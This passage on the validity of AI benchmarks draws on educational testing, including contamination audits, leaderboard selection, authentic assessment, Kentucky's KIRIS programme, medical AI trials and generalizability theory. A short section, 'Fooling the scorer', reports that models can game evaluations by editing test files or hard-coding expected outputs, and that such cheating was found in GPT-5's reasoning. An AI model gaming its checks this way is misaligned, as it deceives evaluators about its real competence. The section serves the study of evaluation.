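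Song and colleagues tested twelve models on 100 multiple-choice questions. In the baseline condition, a model rewrote each question as faithfully as it could, and a second copy of the same model answered from the rewritten version alone. In the noisy conditions, the model produced between one and nine rewrites, each with some information deleted and some irrelevant material added, and the second copy saw them all together. Song and colleagues reason that damaged questions should not produce better answers than a faithful one. If they do, the fragments have probably helped the model recall the original question.

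Five of the twelve models beat their baseline with one noisy rewrite, and ten did with eight. With nine rewrites, 180 answers across all the models changed from wrong to right and 116 from right to wrong.

This pattern has a simpler explanation. Suppose each noisy rewrite has an even chance of keeping a detail that the question depends on. Nine independent rewrites would then all lose it only once in 512 times. The baseline has only one rewrite, so nothing corrects a mistake in it. Song and colleagues acknowledge that several rewrites can complement each other, but assume that the benefit is small because the baseline is nearly complete. They did not test this by giving the models nine faithful rewrites. In the only comparison with equal numbers, one noisy rewrite did worse than one faithful one, with 112 answers improving and 150 getting worse.

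The scores also suggest technical failures. Qwen3.5-122B got none of the 100 questions right with three to seven rewrites, then 54 with eight. Even if every question had ten options, blind guessing would get all 100 wrong only about once in 38,000 attempts, so the model probably failed to return answers the software could read. Qwen3.5-35B also scored zero in three conditions, and together these two models account for 37 of the 64 net improvements with nine rewrites. Song and colleagues also count any gain as a violation, and 15 of the 62 violations they report are gains of one question.

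The audit therefore does not establish contamination. A better audit would include several faithful rewrites in the baseline and repeat the experiment with newly written questions. If garbling helped just as much on questions that no model could have seen, memorization could not explain the improvement.

### Choosing results and fooling the scorer

AI developers can sometimes test several versions of a model and report only the best score, which a school cannot do with its pupils' examination attempts. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reports that a few companies could privately test several versions on it and withdraw scores they did not like. One company tested 27 versions before releasing a model that ranked second.

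Choosing the best of many results inflates a score even if no version was prepared for the test. Suppose 27 versions of the model in the running example each have an 82 per cent chance of repairing any given program. On a 200-item benchmark, the highest-scoring version would typically score about 87 per cent. If the versions differ in quality, as they may, part of its lead can be real, and a fresh test of that version would show how much.

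Fooling the scorer is different because a model can do it on a task it has never seen. Benny did something like this when he changed his answers to match the key. A model asked to repair a program might edit the test file so that every repair passes, or write code that returns the expected results only for the tested inputs. METR's review of GPT-5's written reasoning detected many cases of cheating, which is direct evidence that models do such things. *BAITBENCH* measures the tendency under controlled conditions by planting optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and recording how often AI agents take them. New questions would not remove this kind of inflation if the scoring software stayed the same, because the same trick would work on them.

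### Do rankings survive?

Moritz Hardt, who contributed to the work on equal preparation, accepts most criticisms of benchmarks but argues that benchmarks have still been useful. His essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, observes that models' accuracy changes from one dataset to another but their ranking often stays the same. On this view, the ranking is the useful scientific result.

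The best evidence comes from image classification. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed. A straight line described the relationship well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

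The slope matters because researchers had spent years tuning models against the same ImageNet images. If later models had improved only on those images, they should have lost the most accuracy on new ones. They lost slightly less than earlier models, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. AlexNet, the 2012 network, fell from 56.5 to 44.0 per cent, and the best model fell from 82.9 to 72.2.

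Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder, but if so, they were harder for models rather than people. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, five people lost less than one percentage point on the new set, while three models lost 5 to 8 points. The old scores therefore made the models look closer to human accuracy than they were on similar images, even though the ranking of the models was sound.

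*ImageNot* (2024) went further by building a dataset as large as ImageNet but very different in other ways. When researchers trained and tested the main model designs from the ImageNet era on it, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

These image classifiers had all learned from the same training set as their competitors, or from one that researchers controlled, but language models have not. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that giving 56 models equal preparation changed their GSM8K rankings by an average of 7.7 places, and one model's by 21. Hardt warns that a worse model may have "simply crammed better for the test". Schools also differ in how they prepare students. If every school inflated its scores by ten points, their ranking would stay the same, but some teach the answers and others do not.

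In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested whether equal preparation restores stable rankings. For each of 24 benchmarks, they fine-tuned 61 models on the benchmark's training questions, then ranked the models on that benchmark. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average put about 88 per cent of model pairs in the same order, up from 76 per cent.

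More agreement does not prove that the rankings are right. After equal preparation, a single factor explained 86 per cent of the variation in scores, but that factor may largely reflect model size. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns, and larger models usually learn more from the same training. Kearns's warning about age and ability therefore applies here.

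The new ranking also measures something different. LM-Harmony, a public leaderboard that uses the method, compares the choice between models to one between a weaker student who crammed and a stronger one who was unprepared. A firm that plans to train a model on its own code should choose the stronger model, while one that will use the model without further training should choose whichever repairs more programs now, provided that the model's preparation also helps it repair faults in the firm's code.

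Equal preparation may also weaken the incentive to cram. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) treats developers as players who want a high rank but have to pay for benchmark-specific training. It proves that ordinary leaderboards generally have no stable outcome. A developer just behind a competitor can overtake it with a little more training, which gives the competitor a reason to respond. If the organiser first gives every model the same training, further training brings smaller gains. Under certain conditions, the only stable outcome is that no developer trains further and the ranking follows underlying quality. In one case study, after 3,000 steps of shared training, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking. The proof treats quality as a single quantity and does not cover leaked answers or fooled scorers.

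### Inflation and real progress

AI has made real progress, even if some benchmark scores are inflated. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in Understanding AI, reports that Alpöge found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude could not have memorised the proof, because no proof was known. High scores on unpublished physics problems also point to a real rise in competence.

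But such a proof is evidence of what a model can achieve with expert guidance, while a benchmark score is meant to measure how often it succeeds on a certain kind of task. Leaked solutions could still add several points to the program-repair score of a model that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

A score gain can include both progress and inflation, and the subtraction used for school scores separates them. Suppose the company's previous model repaired 60 per cent of the 200 programs and the new one repairs 82 per cent. On newly written programs, the old model repairs 58 per cent and the new one 73. The published score rose by 22 percentage points and the audit score by 15, so inflation accounts for 7 points of the gain. This comparison requires that both models have the same tools and number of attempts, and that the new programs are as hard as the old ones.

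## Do realistic tasks measure competence better than exam questions?

Teaching to the test does harm partly because most tests are not worth teaching to. A learner preparing for a road test practises driving, but a pupil who practises circling one of three umbrellas may learn nothing useful outside the test. In the late 1980s, several American reformers concluded that schools would always prepare pupils for tests that mattered, and they wanted to change the tests so that preparing for them meant doing the work itself.

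### Tests worth teaching to

*The Case for Authentic Assessment* (Wiggins, 1990) calls an assessment authentic when it directly examines how students perform on worthwhile intellectual tasks, such as running an experiment or revising an essay until it works for the reader. Wiggins regards ordinary test items as simplified substitutes for these tasks. Musicians and soldiers rehearse exactly what they will be tested on, and Wiggins argues that this does not make their results less valid. He therefore thinks students should know the tasks in advance, as a lawyer knows which case is coming up.

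An authentic task need not be practical. Wiggins's favourite example in a later essay, *What is "authentic assessment"?*, comes from pure mathematics. Pythagoras' theorem says that the squares on the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle have the same total area as the square on the longest side. Students investigate whether this is also true of rhombuses drawn on the sides. It is if all three rhombuses have the same angles, because each area is then the same fraction of the corresponding square. To find this, students have to experiment and then argue for a general rule, as mathematicians do.

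Fred Newmann and colleagues proposed three criteria in *A Guide to Authentic Instruction and Assessment* (1995). Students should construct knowledge instead of reproducing it, use the methods of a discipline, and produce something with value beyond school. In *A systems approach to educational testing*, Frederiksen and Collins (1989) call a test "systemically valid" if it leads schools to change their teaching in ways that develop the skill the test is meant to measure. According to *Validating Assessment for Learning*, their model makes teaching to the test "a valid activity".

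Some evidence suggests that demanding work of this kind helps pupils. In *Authentic Intellectual Work and Standardized Tests* (2001), Newmann, Bryk and Nagaoka scored the assignments that Chicago teachers set. Pupils whose teachers set more demanding assignments gained about 20 per cent more in a year than the national average on the multiple-choice Iowa test. The study did not assign pupils to teachers at random, so the gains may have come from better teaching in general rather than from the assignments. It also concerns what pupils learn, not whether realistic tests measure that learning more accurately. Wiggins conceded that conventional tests were probably adequate for only monitoring performance, which is how most AI benchmarks are used.

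### The parts of a realistic task

A test can be realistic in some ways and artificial in others. *A Five-Dimensional Framework for Authentic Assessment* (Gulikers, Bastiaens and Kirschner, 2004) separates five dimensions of authenticity. A similar division works for the running example.

| Part | The 200-program benchmark | A programmer's job |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Repair a short function that contains one fault | Work out from a vague complaint whether there is a fault, and where |
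| Setting | One request, complete in itself | Colleagues to ask, other work to protect, a customer waiting |
| Tools | Whatever the evaluators allow | The whole code base, its history, a debugger |
| Product | A corrected function | A change that other people can review and maintain |
| Criteria | Correct results on several lists | The fault stays fixed, nothing else breaks, and colleagues accept the change |

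Some of these parts matter much more than others. When METR asked project maintainers to judge patches that had already passed automatic tests, it changed only the criteria, and the maintainers judged about half of the patches unacceptable. Adding a ringing telephone would make the setting more realistic but would make no difference to a model. Evaluators therefore need to find out which differences between the test and the job change the result, which they can do by varying one part at a time.

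### Messick's objection

In *The Interplay of Evidence and Consequences in the Validation of Performance Assessments* (1994), Messick held performance assessments to the same standards as every other test. Reformers recommended these assessments as "authentic" and "direct." "Authentic" implies that the test leaves out nothing important, and "direct" implies that nothing irrelevant affects the score. Messick had already identified such omissions and irrelevant influences as the two threats to validity, and he wanted evidence that a test described in these words avoids both.

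A single realistic task can easily test too little of the skill it is meant to measure. Suppose a firm gives a model an afternoon to find a real fault in its payroll system. If the fault is a rounding error, evaluators learn little about how the model handles dates, missing data or two processes that interfere with each other. In the same afternoon, they could have tested it on a hundred short programs with many kinds of fault. Performance also varies a great deal from task to task. A realistic task can also measure things unrelated to the skill, for instance if the model finds the error but cannot operate the firm's unusual ticketing software.

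Messick also distinguished performances that are themselves the target of assessment from those that are only a vehicle for measuring an ability. A violinist's recital is the target if we want to know how well she plays that programme, and a vehicle if an orchestra wants to know how she will play everything else. Wiggins's comparison with music works well when the performance is the target, but when it is a vehicle, months spent rehearsing one concerto would make the recital a worse guide to the rest of her playing.

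Employers have checked more often than schools whether test results predict later performance, by comparing applicants' results with how well they later did at work, usually as rated by supervisors. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reviewed this research and estimated an average correlation of .33 for work samples, in which applicants carry out part of the job, and .40 for written tests of job knowledge. The two averages come from different jobs and studies, so they do not prove that written tests are better, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that realism alone makes a test predict better.

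### Kentucky's experiment

Kentucky tried the reformers' idea statewide through KIRIS, a testing programme that began in 1992. It relied mainly on questions that pupils answered in their own words, along with portfolios of classwork and "performance events". In one event, fourth graders in teams of four worked from a sheet of ladybird pictures. The state gave money to schools whose scores rose enough and put staff on probation at some schools whose scores fell.

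Scores rose quickly. According to a timeline in The Chicago Reporter, the 1993–94 results showed that 95 per cent of schools had improved over two years, and 40 per cent had earned rewards totalling $26 million.

Koretz and Barron tested these gains in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), using the National Assessment as an audit test. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation on KIRIS and slipped slightly on the National Assessment. The mathematics results, in standard deviations, were these:

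| Gain, 1992 to 1996 | KIRIS | National Assessment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth grade | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Eighth grade | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.39 |

If the National Assessment is a fair check, roughly three quarters of the reported gain in mathematics was inflation. It may not be entirely fair, because Kentucky's teachers were following the state's own goals, and a national test could miss some of what their pupils had learned. But researchers also asked why the gains did not appear on the ACT, a college entrance test (Education Week, 1998). Teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills.

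The Chicago Reporter's timeline records that the state reused the 1992–93 tests the following year, so teachers and pupils could easily become familiar with the questions. Wiggins had recommended known tasks, but knowing which persuasive letter the test will require lets pupils practise that answer, while knowing only that they will write one encourages them to practise the skill. New questions would not have removed the problem entirely, since teachers could still neglect whatever the test left out. Koretz wrote in Education Week in 2008 that KIRIS produced some of the worst score inflation on record, although the programme was based on official standards.

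Defenders of the programme replied that the pupils really did improve. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reports that Kentucky's fourth graders read better on the National Assessment in 1998 than in 1994, even after a researcher adjusted for pupils whom schools had excluded from the test. That is good evidence of learning, but it comes from a later period than the steepest rise on KIRIS. Defenders also blamed the high stakes. *Kentucky's Assessment Program*, by FairTest, a group that campaigns against the misuse of standardised tests, cites a computing error that made some schools' scores too low. Correcting it obliged the state to pay more rewards.

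The second reply is probably right. No state ran the same system of rewards with multiple-choice questions, so Kentucky's results do not show that scores inflate more on performance tasks than on other tests. But reformers had offered these tasks as a way to make high-stakes testing safe. Linn had warned in 1992 that the tasks might end drill in multiple-choice formats without removing the other harms of high-stakes testing. He also warned that because reformers justified the new tests by their effects on teaching, they needed separate evidence of those effects.

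### From "knows" to "does" in medicine

Medicine has taken realistic assessment further than schools have. George Miller's *The Assessment of Clinical Skills/Competence/Performance* (1990) divides assessment into four levels. A student "knows" the facts about chest pain, "knows how" to use them on a written case, "shows how" by examining someone under test conditions, and "does" it with real patients when no examiner is watching. In the running example, listing common faults tests whether a model "knows", explaining how to trace a fault tests whether it "knows how", and repairing the 200 programs tests whether it "shows how". Only the model's record in a firm's own code is evidence of what it "does".

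To test the third level, medical schools use simulated patients, people trained to present the same symptoms and history to every candidate. Candidates move from room to room, perhaps taking a history in one and explaining bad news in the next, while examiners fill in a checklist. Using many short encounters partly answers Messick's objection about coverage, but it also makes the examination expensive. The American licensing examination included a day of simulated patients from 2004, which by the end cost candidates about $1,300. The organisers suspended that part during the pandemic and announced in 2021 that they would not bring it back.

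Rethans and colleagues (1991) studied whether doctors' performance in an examination predicts their performance at work. They sent simulated patients unannounced to the practices of 36 Dutch general practitioners, then examined the same doctors on the same kinds of case. The doctors did more of what good practice required when they knew they were being examined. Their scores in the two settings hardly correlated until the researchers adjusted for consultation length, which suggests that time pressure made the doctors' performance at work differ from their performance in the examination.

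A much larger study found a modest connection between doctors' communication scores and later complaints against them. Tamblyn and colleagues (2007) followed 3,424 doctors for up to twelve years, all of whom had taken Canada's clinical skills examination, and counted the complaints that regulators upheld or otherwise took seriously. Doctors who scored two standard deviations lower on communication with simulated patients had a 38 per cent higher rate of such complaints. The communication score helped to predict complaints even after the researchers allowed for written examination results, so the examination with simulated patients measured something that the cheaper written one missed.

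Even so, medicine does not rely on an examination to decide when a doctor can work alone. Olle ten Cate, a Dutch medical educator, proposed in 2005 that supervisors entrust trainees with one activity at a time. A trainee first watches, then acts with the supervisor in the room, then with the supervisor within reach, and finally alone. The assessment uses real patients, and the supervision limits the harm if the trainee is not ready.

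### GDPval and the professional's desk

The closest AI counterpart to a professional work sample is GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025 and Patwardhan and colleagues describe in *GDPval: Evaluating AI Model Performance on Real-World Economically Valuable Tasks*. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The tasks usually come with files to work from and would take a professional about seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation compare the model's work with a professional's, without being told which is which, and choose the better one or declare a tie.

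In the original results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 per cent of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0 per cent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and has released stronger models since. Ties count in the model's favour, so equal performance would give a score somewhat above 50 per cent. For example, if two equally good workers tied a tenth of the time, each would win or tie 55 per cent of their comparisons.

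The graders often disagreed. Pairs of human experts agreed 71 per cent of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the human experts 66 per cent of the time. Two graders choosing at random would agree half the time. Some disagreement is expected when both pieces of work are good. Disagreement matters little for a large lead, but it would matter for a gap of two or three points between models.

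GDPval's tasks and products are realistic, but its setting is much less so. The model receives a complete brief and delivers its work once, whereas an accountant may spend much of those seven hours finding out what the client wants. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts so that GPT-5 had to work out more of the context, it did worse. The win rate also counts all losses equally. When experts rated GPT-5's failures, about 3 per cent were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. An employer might refuse a model that usually wins if it occasionally ruins a client, yet accept one that loses half the time by a narrow margin.

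### Diagnosis without a patient, prescriptions with one

Medical AI has now been tested both in a demanding simulation and in a trial with real patients. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study in *Science* that compared the company's system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

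This is much more realistic than the licensing questions in MedQA, which include every relevant fact and a list of answers. Choosing what to ask is a central part of diagnosis, and the system did far better than the physicians on the whole exercise. The emergency cases matter most here because the journal's cases are famously unusual, and a generalist would normally refer such patients to a specialist.

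The study still leaves out much of a doctor's work, such as feeling an abdomen, noticing that a patient looks frightened, or coaxing a history out of someone who is confused. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025) describes an earlier version of the test, in which a language model had the case file, released findings on request, and generated plausible results for tests that the real doctors had never ordered. Patients are often less clear and consistent than a file of this kind. Published cases also have a diagnosis to find, so they cannot show how often a system would order tests for someone who only needs reassurance. The exercise ends before treatment and follow-up. In Miller's terms, the system "shows how" to diagnose, but there is no evidence yet about what it "does" in a clinic.

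Utah has begun to collect such evidence for a much narrower activity. In October 2026, the state approved a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes for new acne patients without a doctor's visit. *Becker's Hospital Review* describes how the supervision loosens:

| Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards |
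| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. This is close to ten Cate's scheme because it covers one activity, limits the risks and increases trust in stages. But the stages depend on the number of patients, whereas a hospital supervisor decides when a particular trainee is ready.

Those numbers can rule out only fairly common errors. If the physician finds nothing wrong in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, because a system with that rate would get through 100 independent cases without an error about 5 per cent of the time. After 500 clean cases, the corresponding limit is 0.6 per cent. That may be low enough for acne creams, but not for a drug that can kill. Some errors, such as choosing a treatment that irritates the skin or fails to work, also take weeks to appear, and a physician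 who reads only the prescription will not see them. The pilot can therefore provide evidence about "does" only if someone follows up the patients.

### When the tasks are realistic but the marking is not

Teaching is an even harder case than prescribing, since experts disagree about what counts as good work. *Towards an Evaluation Methodology for AI in Second Language Education* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of L2-Bench, a benchmark of tasks such as planning an English lesson or giving a learner feedback. The researchers asked 39 postgraduate students to rate 325 tasks on two scales from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.24 for whether the task represented a realistic teaching situation, but 3.93 for whether the marking criteria could distinguish good answers from poor ones. The raters' agreement about the criteria was no better than chance.

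Most of those students had never taught, so *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 221 practitioners from 45 countries, including teachers and assessment specialists. The ratings rose to 4.42 for realism and 4.18 for the criteria, which narrowed the gap between the two.

The criteria matter more than these ratings suggest. When practitioners used them to mark the benchmark's own reference answers, which were supposed to be close to perfect, they passed them only 80.9 per cent of the time. Either the reference answers were worse than expected, or the criteria penalised acceptable teaching. When practitioners marked the same answers, their pass or fail verdicts matched 89.8 per cent of the time. But passes were so common that chance alone would have produced matches about 84 per cent of the time, and agreement on a scale that corrects for chance was only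 0.362.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest on L2-Bench with 85.5 per cent, ahead of GPT 5.4 with 84.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 83.4. Edgell and colleagues caution that flaws in the marking could explain the differences between these three. Models did well at planning lessons and less well at conversation and feedback. A single exchange also represents those two activities worst. A teacher giving feedback, for example, sees what the learner does with it and tries again. The benchmark does not measure whether anybody learns more English from the models' work, which is what a school choosing a model would care about most.

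### What realism costs and how to check that it works

Realistic tests are expensive, which limits how much of a domain they can cover. Wiggins estimated that scoring costs about $2 per student for tasks that need a judge, compared with 1 cent for multiple choice. The tasks in GDPval, at seven hours each, represent more than 9,000 hours of professional work, not counting grading. Model graders can reduce the cost of marking, but they make their own errors, and someone still has to collect tasks that resemble the job and establish what a good result would be.

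Realistic tests can reveal failures that exam questions cannot detect. A model that repairs every short function correctly may still misread a vague complaint, break another part of the system or write code that is hard to maintain. A realistic test will reveal such failures only if it includes the parts of the job that cause them, and experts' judgement that a task looks real is weak evidence that it does.

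Better evidence would resemble the Canadian study. A software firm could test several models on both the 200-program benchmark and a smaller set of realistic tasks, then assign incoming faults to the models at random and have a programmer check each repair. After some months, the firm would know how often each model's repairs had failed and how much of the programmers' time they had taken. The realistic tasks would be worth using if they predicted those outcomes better than the benchmark did, or if the two together predicted them better than the benchmark alone. With only a handful of models, the firm would learn more by comparing kinds of fault. For example, a model that did poorly on realistic tasks involving dates should also fail more often when it repairs date handling at work.

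The firm would need to repeat the comparison once developers had started training for its realistic tasks. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026), a chapter on accountability testing, endorses Koretz's conclusion that evidence of validity gathered when little depends on a test is not enough to justify using it for accountability. KIRIS might well have passed such a check in its first year. A developer that trained on thousands of GDPval-like tasks might produce a model that is better at professional work, as Frederiksen and Collins would hope, or one that has mainly learned what graders prefer in a report. Only a later comparison with results at work could show which had happened.

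## How many tasks does a performance test need?

Realistic tasks take so long to write, carry out and mark that a test can usually include only a few. Its scores then depend heavily on which tasks the examiner happened to choose. Researchers can use generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book, to estimate the size of this effect and how many tasks would reduce it to an acceptable level.

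### A score as a sample

An examiner who watches a pupil do one experiment on one day, and has one teacher mark it, could equally well have chosen another experiment, day or teacher. The theory treats the score as a sample from all these possibilities.

In a crossed design, every pupil does the same tasks and the same graders mark every answer. The theory splits the variance of the marks (their average squared distance from the mean) into parts that come from some pupils being better overall, some tasks being harder overall, and some graders being stricter overall. Some variance also comes from interactions, such as person-by-task variation, where different pupils do well on different tasks. For example, if one pupil scores 5 on an electricity task and 2 on an insect task, and a classmate does the reverse, their marks vary even though neither pupil is better overall and neither task is harder.

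With *T* tasks and *G* graders, the generalizability coefficient for ranking people is

ρ² = V(p) / [V(p) + V(pt)/*T* + V(pg)/*G* + V(ptg)/(*T* × *G*)]

V(p) is the variance in people's average scores over all possible tasks and graders, which is what the test is meant to measure. V(pt) is person-by-task variation, V(pg) is variation from particular graders favouring particular people, and V(ptg) is whatever remains, including chance. A coefficient of 0.80, a common minimum for decisions about individuals, means that scores from two separately chosen sets of tasks and graders would correlate at about 0.80.

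Task difficulty and grader strictness do not appear in this formula because they shift everyone's score equally and leave the ranking unchanged. If the aim is instead to estimate one person's level, the error also includes V(t)/*T*, V(g)/*G* and V(tg)/(*T* × *G*).

### From paper towels to riflemen

*Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) applied the theory to five sets of results. In one, schoolchildren investigated which paper towel soaks up the most water and whether sow bugs prefer damp or dry places. Two others came from hands-on mathematics tasks and a California science assessment. The last two came from navy machinists working in a ship's engine room and Marine Corps riflemen doing jobs such as setting up a helicopter landing zone.

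| Data set | People | Person-by-task share of variance | Coefficient for one task and one grader | Tasks needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 50 | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| School mathematics | 105 | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| California science | 120 | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy machinists | 26 | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine riflemen | 150 | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

Graders contributed almost nothing to the variance, and Shavelson and colleagues concluded that one well-trained grader might be enough for tasks like these. (Essays and model graders are harder cases.)

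The mathematics row shows how the number of tasks is calculated. A coefficient of 0.21 means that, of every 100 units of variance relevant to ranking, 21 reflect real differences between pupils and 79 are error. Graders add very little of this error, so averaging over *T* tasks divides the error by *T*. For a coefficient of 0.80, the error must fall to a quarter of the real variance, or 5.25 units, which takes about 15 tasks (79 / 5.25). Five tasks would give a coefficient of 0.57, and ten would give 0.73.

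The same calculation gives 29 tasks for the riflemen, not 35. A person-by-grader component of only half a unit in 100 would be enough to explain the difference, because adding tasks does not reduce that component when there is only one grader.

Pupils' performance varied a good deal even across six "mystery boxes", which all posed the same problem of working out a box's contents by connecting a circuit to it. This is evidence against some reformers' view that these results came from tasks that were too unlike each other. Scoring one task in more detail does not solve the problem either. Some of the riflemen's tasks had as many as 36 separately scored steps, but one task still gave a coefficient of only 0.12.

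The New Standards Project, which piloted performance tasks for a group of American states and school districts, had the same problem with much longer tasks. Linn, Burton and colleagues (1995), in *Generalizability of New Standards Project 1993 Pilot Study Tasks in Mathematics*, analysed six bundles of tasks that took between one and three hours each. In one bundle, the variance between pupils was 0.110 and the pupil-by-task variance was 0.382. Even with 15 such tasks, each marked by two graders, the coefficient would have stayed below 0.80. The best bundle would have needed eight tasks to reach 0.80, which would take at least a full day of testing. Each analysis covered only 37 to 63 pupils, so the figures for any single bundle are rough.

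The Project wanted to know whether each pupil had reached a fixed standard, so Linn and colleagues also calculated how precisely a test could place a pupil on the four-point marking scale. To place a pupil within half a point with 95 per cent confidence, the first bundle would have needed 13 tasks if one grader marked each answer. Adding a second grader for every answer would have reduced that only to 11.

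### A hard task or a bad day?

Most of these pupils did each task only once. If a child did badly on the sow bug experiment, the researchers could not tell whether the child found it difficult or was having a bad day. Cronbach, Linn and two others pointed this out in 1997, and a reanalysis in *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* confirmed that part of the apparent person-by-task variation was change from one occasion to another.

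The 1993 report contained some early evidence of this. Twenty-six of the science pupils did the same two tasks in May and October. Person-by-task variation that persisted across the two occasions made up 32 per cent of the variance, while changes from May to October in how a particular pupil did on a particular task made up 59 per cent. The sample was small and most pupils scored highly, so the exact split is uncertain.

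The correction affects the choice of remedy more than the number of tasks needed. Shavelson and colleagues suggested sorting tasks into similar groups and sampling from each. This helps if pupils are consistently good at some kinds of task and bad at others, but not if their performance on the same task changes between May and October. Adding tasks reduces both kinds of error, because chance variation in a pupil's performance on each task also tends to average out.

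Schools can't easily separate differences between tasks from chance variation between attempts at the same task, because repeating a task takes more class time and pupils remember what they did before. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that people cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts, whereas a language model can answer the same question many times independently. If a model repairs one program in all ten runs and another in none, the results differ because the programs differ. If it repairs each program in five of ten runs, any difference between a single run on one and a single run on the other is due to chance.

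Chance strongly affects the scores of agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps using tools. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work on real business software, one agent scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times each on the 500 software faults in SWE-bench Verified. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent solved 34.4 per cent of the tasks in an average run. Given five attempts at each task, it would solve 52.9 per cent at least once but only 15.5 per cent every time.

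Setting a model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks its most likely next word, did not remove this variation, because small numerical differences in the computation can still change the output. Evaluators also need to check that repeated runs produce new output. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) asked model graders to mark the same answers again, but the software initially returned stored copies of the earlier marks 99.8 per cent of the time, which would have made the graders appear perfectly consistent.

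### Models in place of pupils

To apply the theory to a benchmark, evaluators put models where the pupils were. If software does the marking, the grader terms disappear, and with *R* runs of each task the coefficient for ranking models becomes

ρ² = V(m) / [V(m) + V(mt)/*T* + V(run)/(*T* × *R*)]

V(m) is the variance between models' true averages, V(mt) is model-by-task variation, and V(run) is variation between runs of the same model on the same task. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using the theory with language models, describes runs as "nested" because the third run of one model doesn't correspond to the third run of another.

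A school study may include hundreds of pupils, but a benchmark often compares only a handful of models, which makes V(m) hard to estimate. Anand compared 42 AI systems (14 models with three prompts each), and the uncertainty in the variance between systems was still larger than the estimate. The coefficient also depends on the choice of models. When Anand kept only ten leading models, real differences between systems fell to between 1.9 and 4.2 per cent of the variance on three of four question sets. An evaluator could therefore raise a benchmark's coefficient without improving its questions by adding a few obsolete models to the comparison.

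Related models make V(m) even harder to estimate, but they make comparisons between two models more precise. Models with similar overall scores tend to do poorly on the same questions, so when two such models answer the same set, much of the luck in choosing the questions cancels out.

For these reasons, Anand prefers to report the smallest gap between two models that would be statistically significant:

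gap = 1.96 × √(2 × [V(mt)/*T* + V(run)/(*T* × *R*)])

This formula does not contain V(m), so evaluators can calculate its result fairly precisely even with few models. In Anand's data, the result was uncertain by only about 7 per cent either way. Many published claims look weak by this measure. Anand found 17 papers reporting an improvement on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark graded by a model, and every improvement was smaller than the smallest gap the benchmark could detect. That comparison relied on Anand's own marking scheme, which was less precise than MT-Bench's.

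### More runs or more programs?

Suppose, for illustration, that models in the running example repair about 80 per cent of programs on average, and that the variance of a single result, scored 0 or 1, divides as follows.

- Differences between models: 0.002
- Differences in difficulty between programs: 0.068
- Model-by-program variation: 0.030
- Variation between runs: 0.060

The company can then compare three designs.

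| Design | Attempts per model | Coefficient for ranking | Smallest significant gap between two models | Margin of error for one model's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 programs, 1 run | 200 | 0.82 | 5.9 points | ±5.5 points |
| 200 programs, 5 runs | 1,000 | 0.90 | 4.0 points | ±4.6 points |
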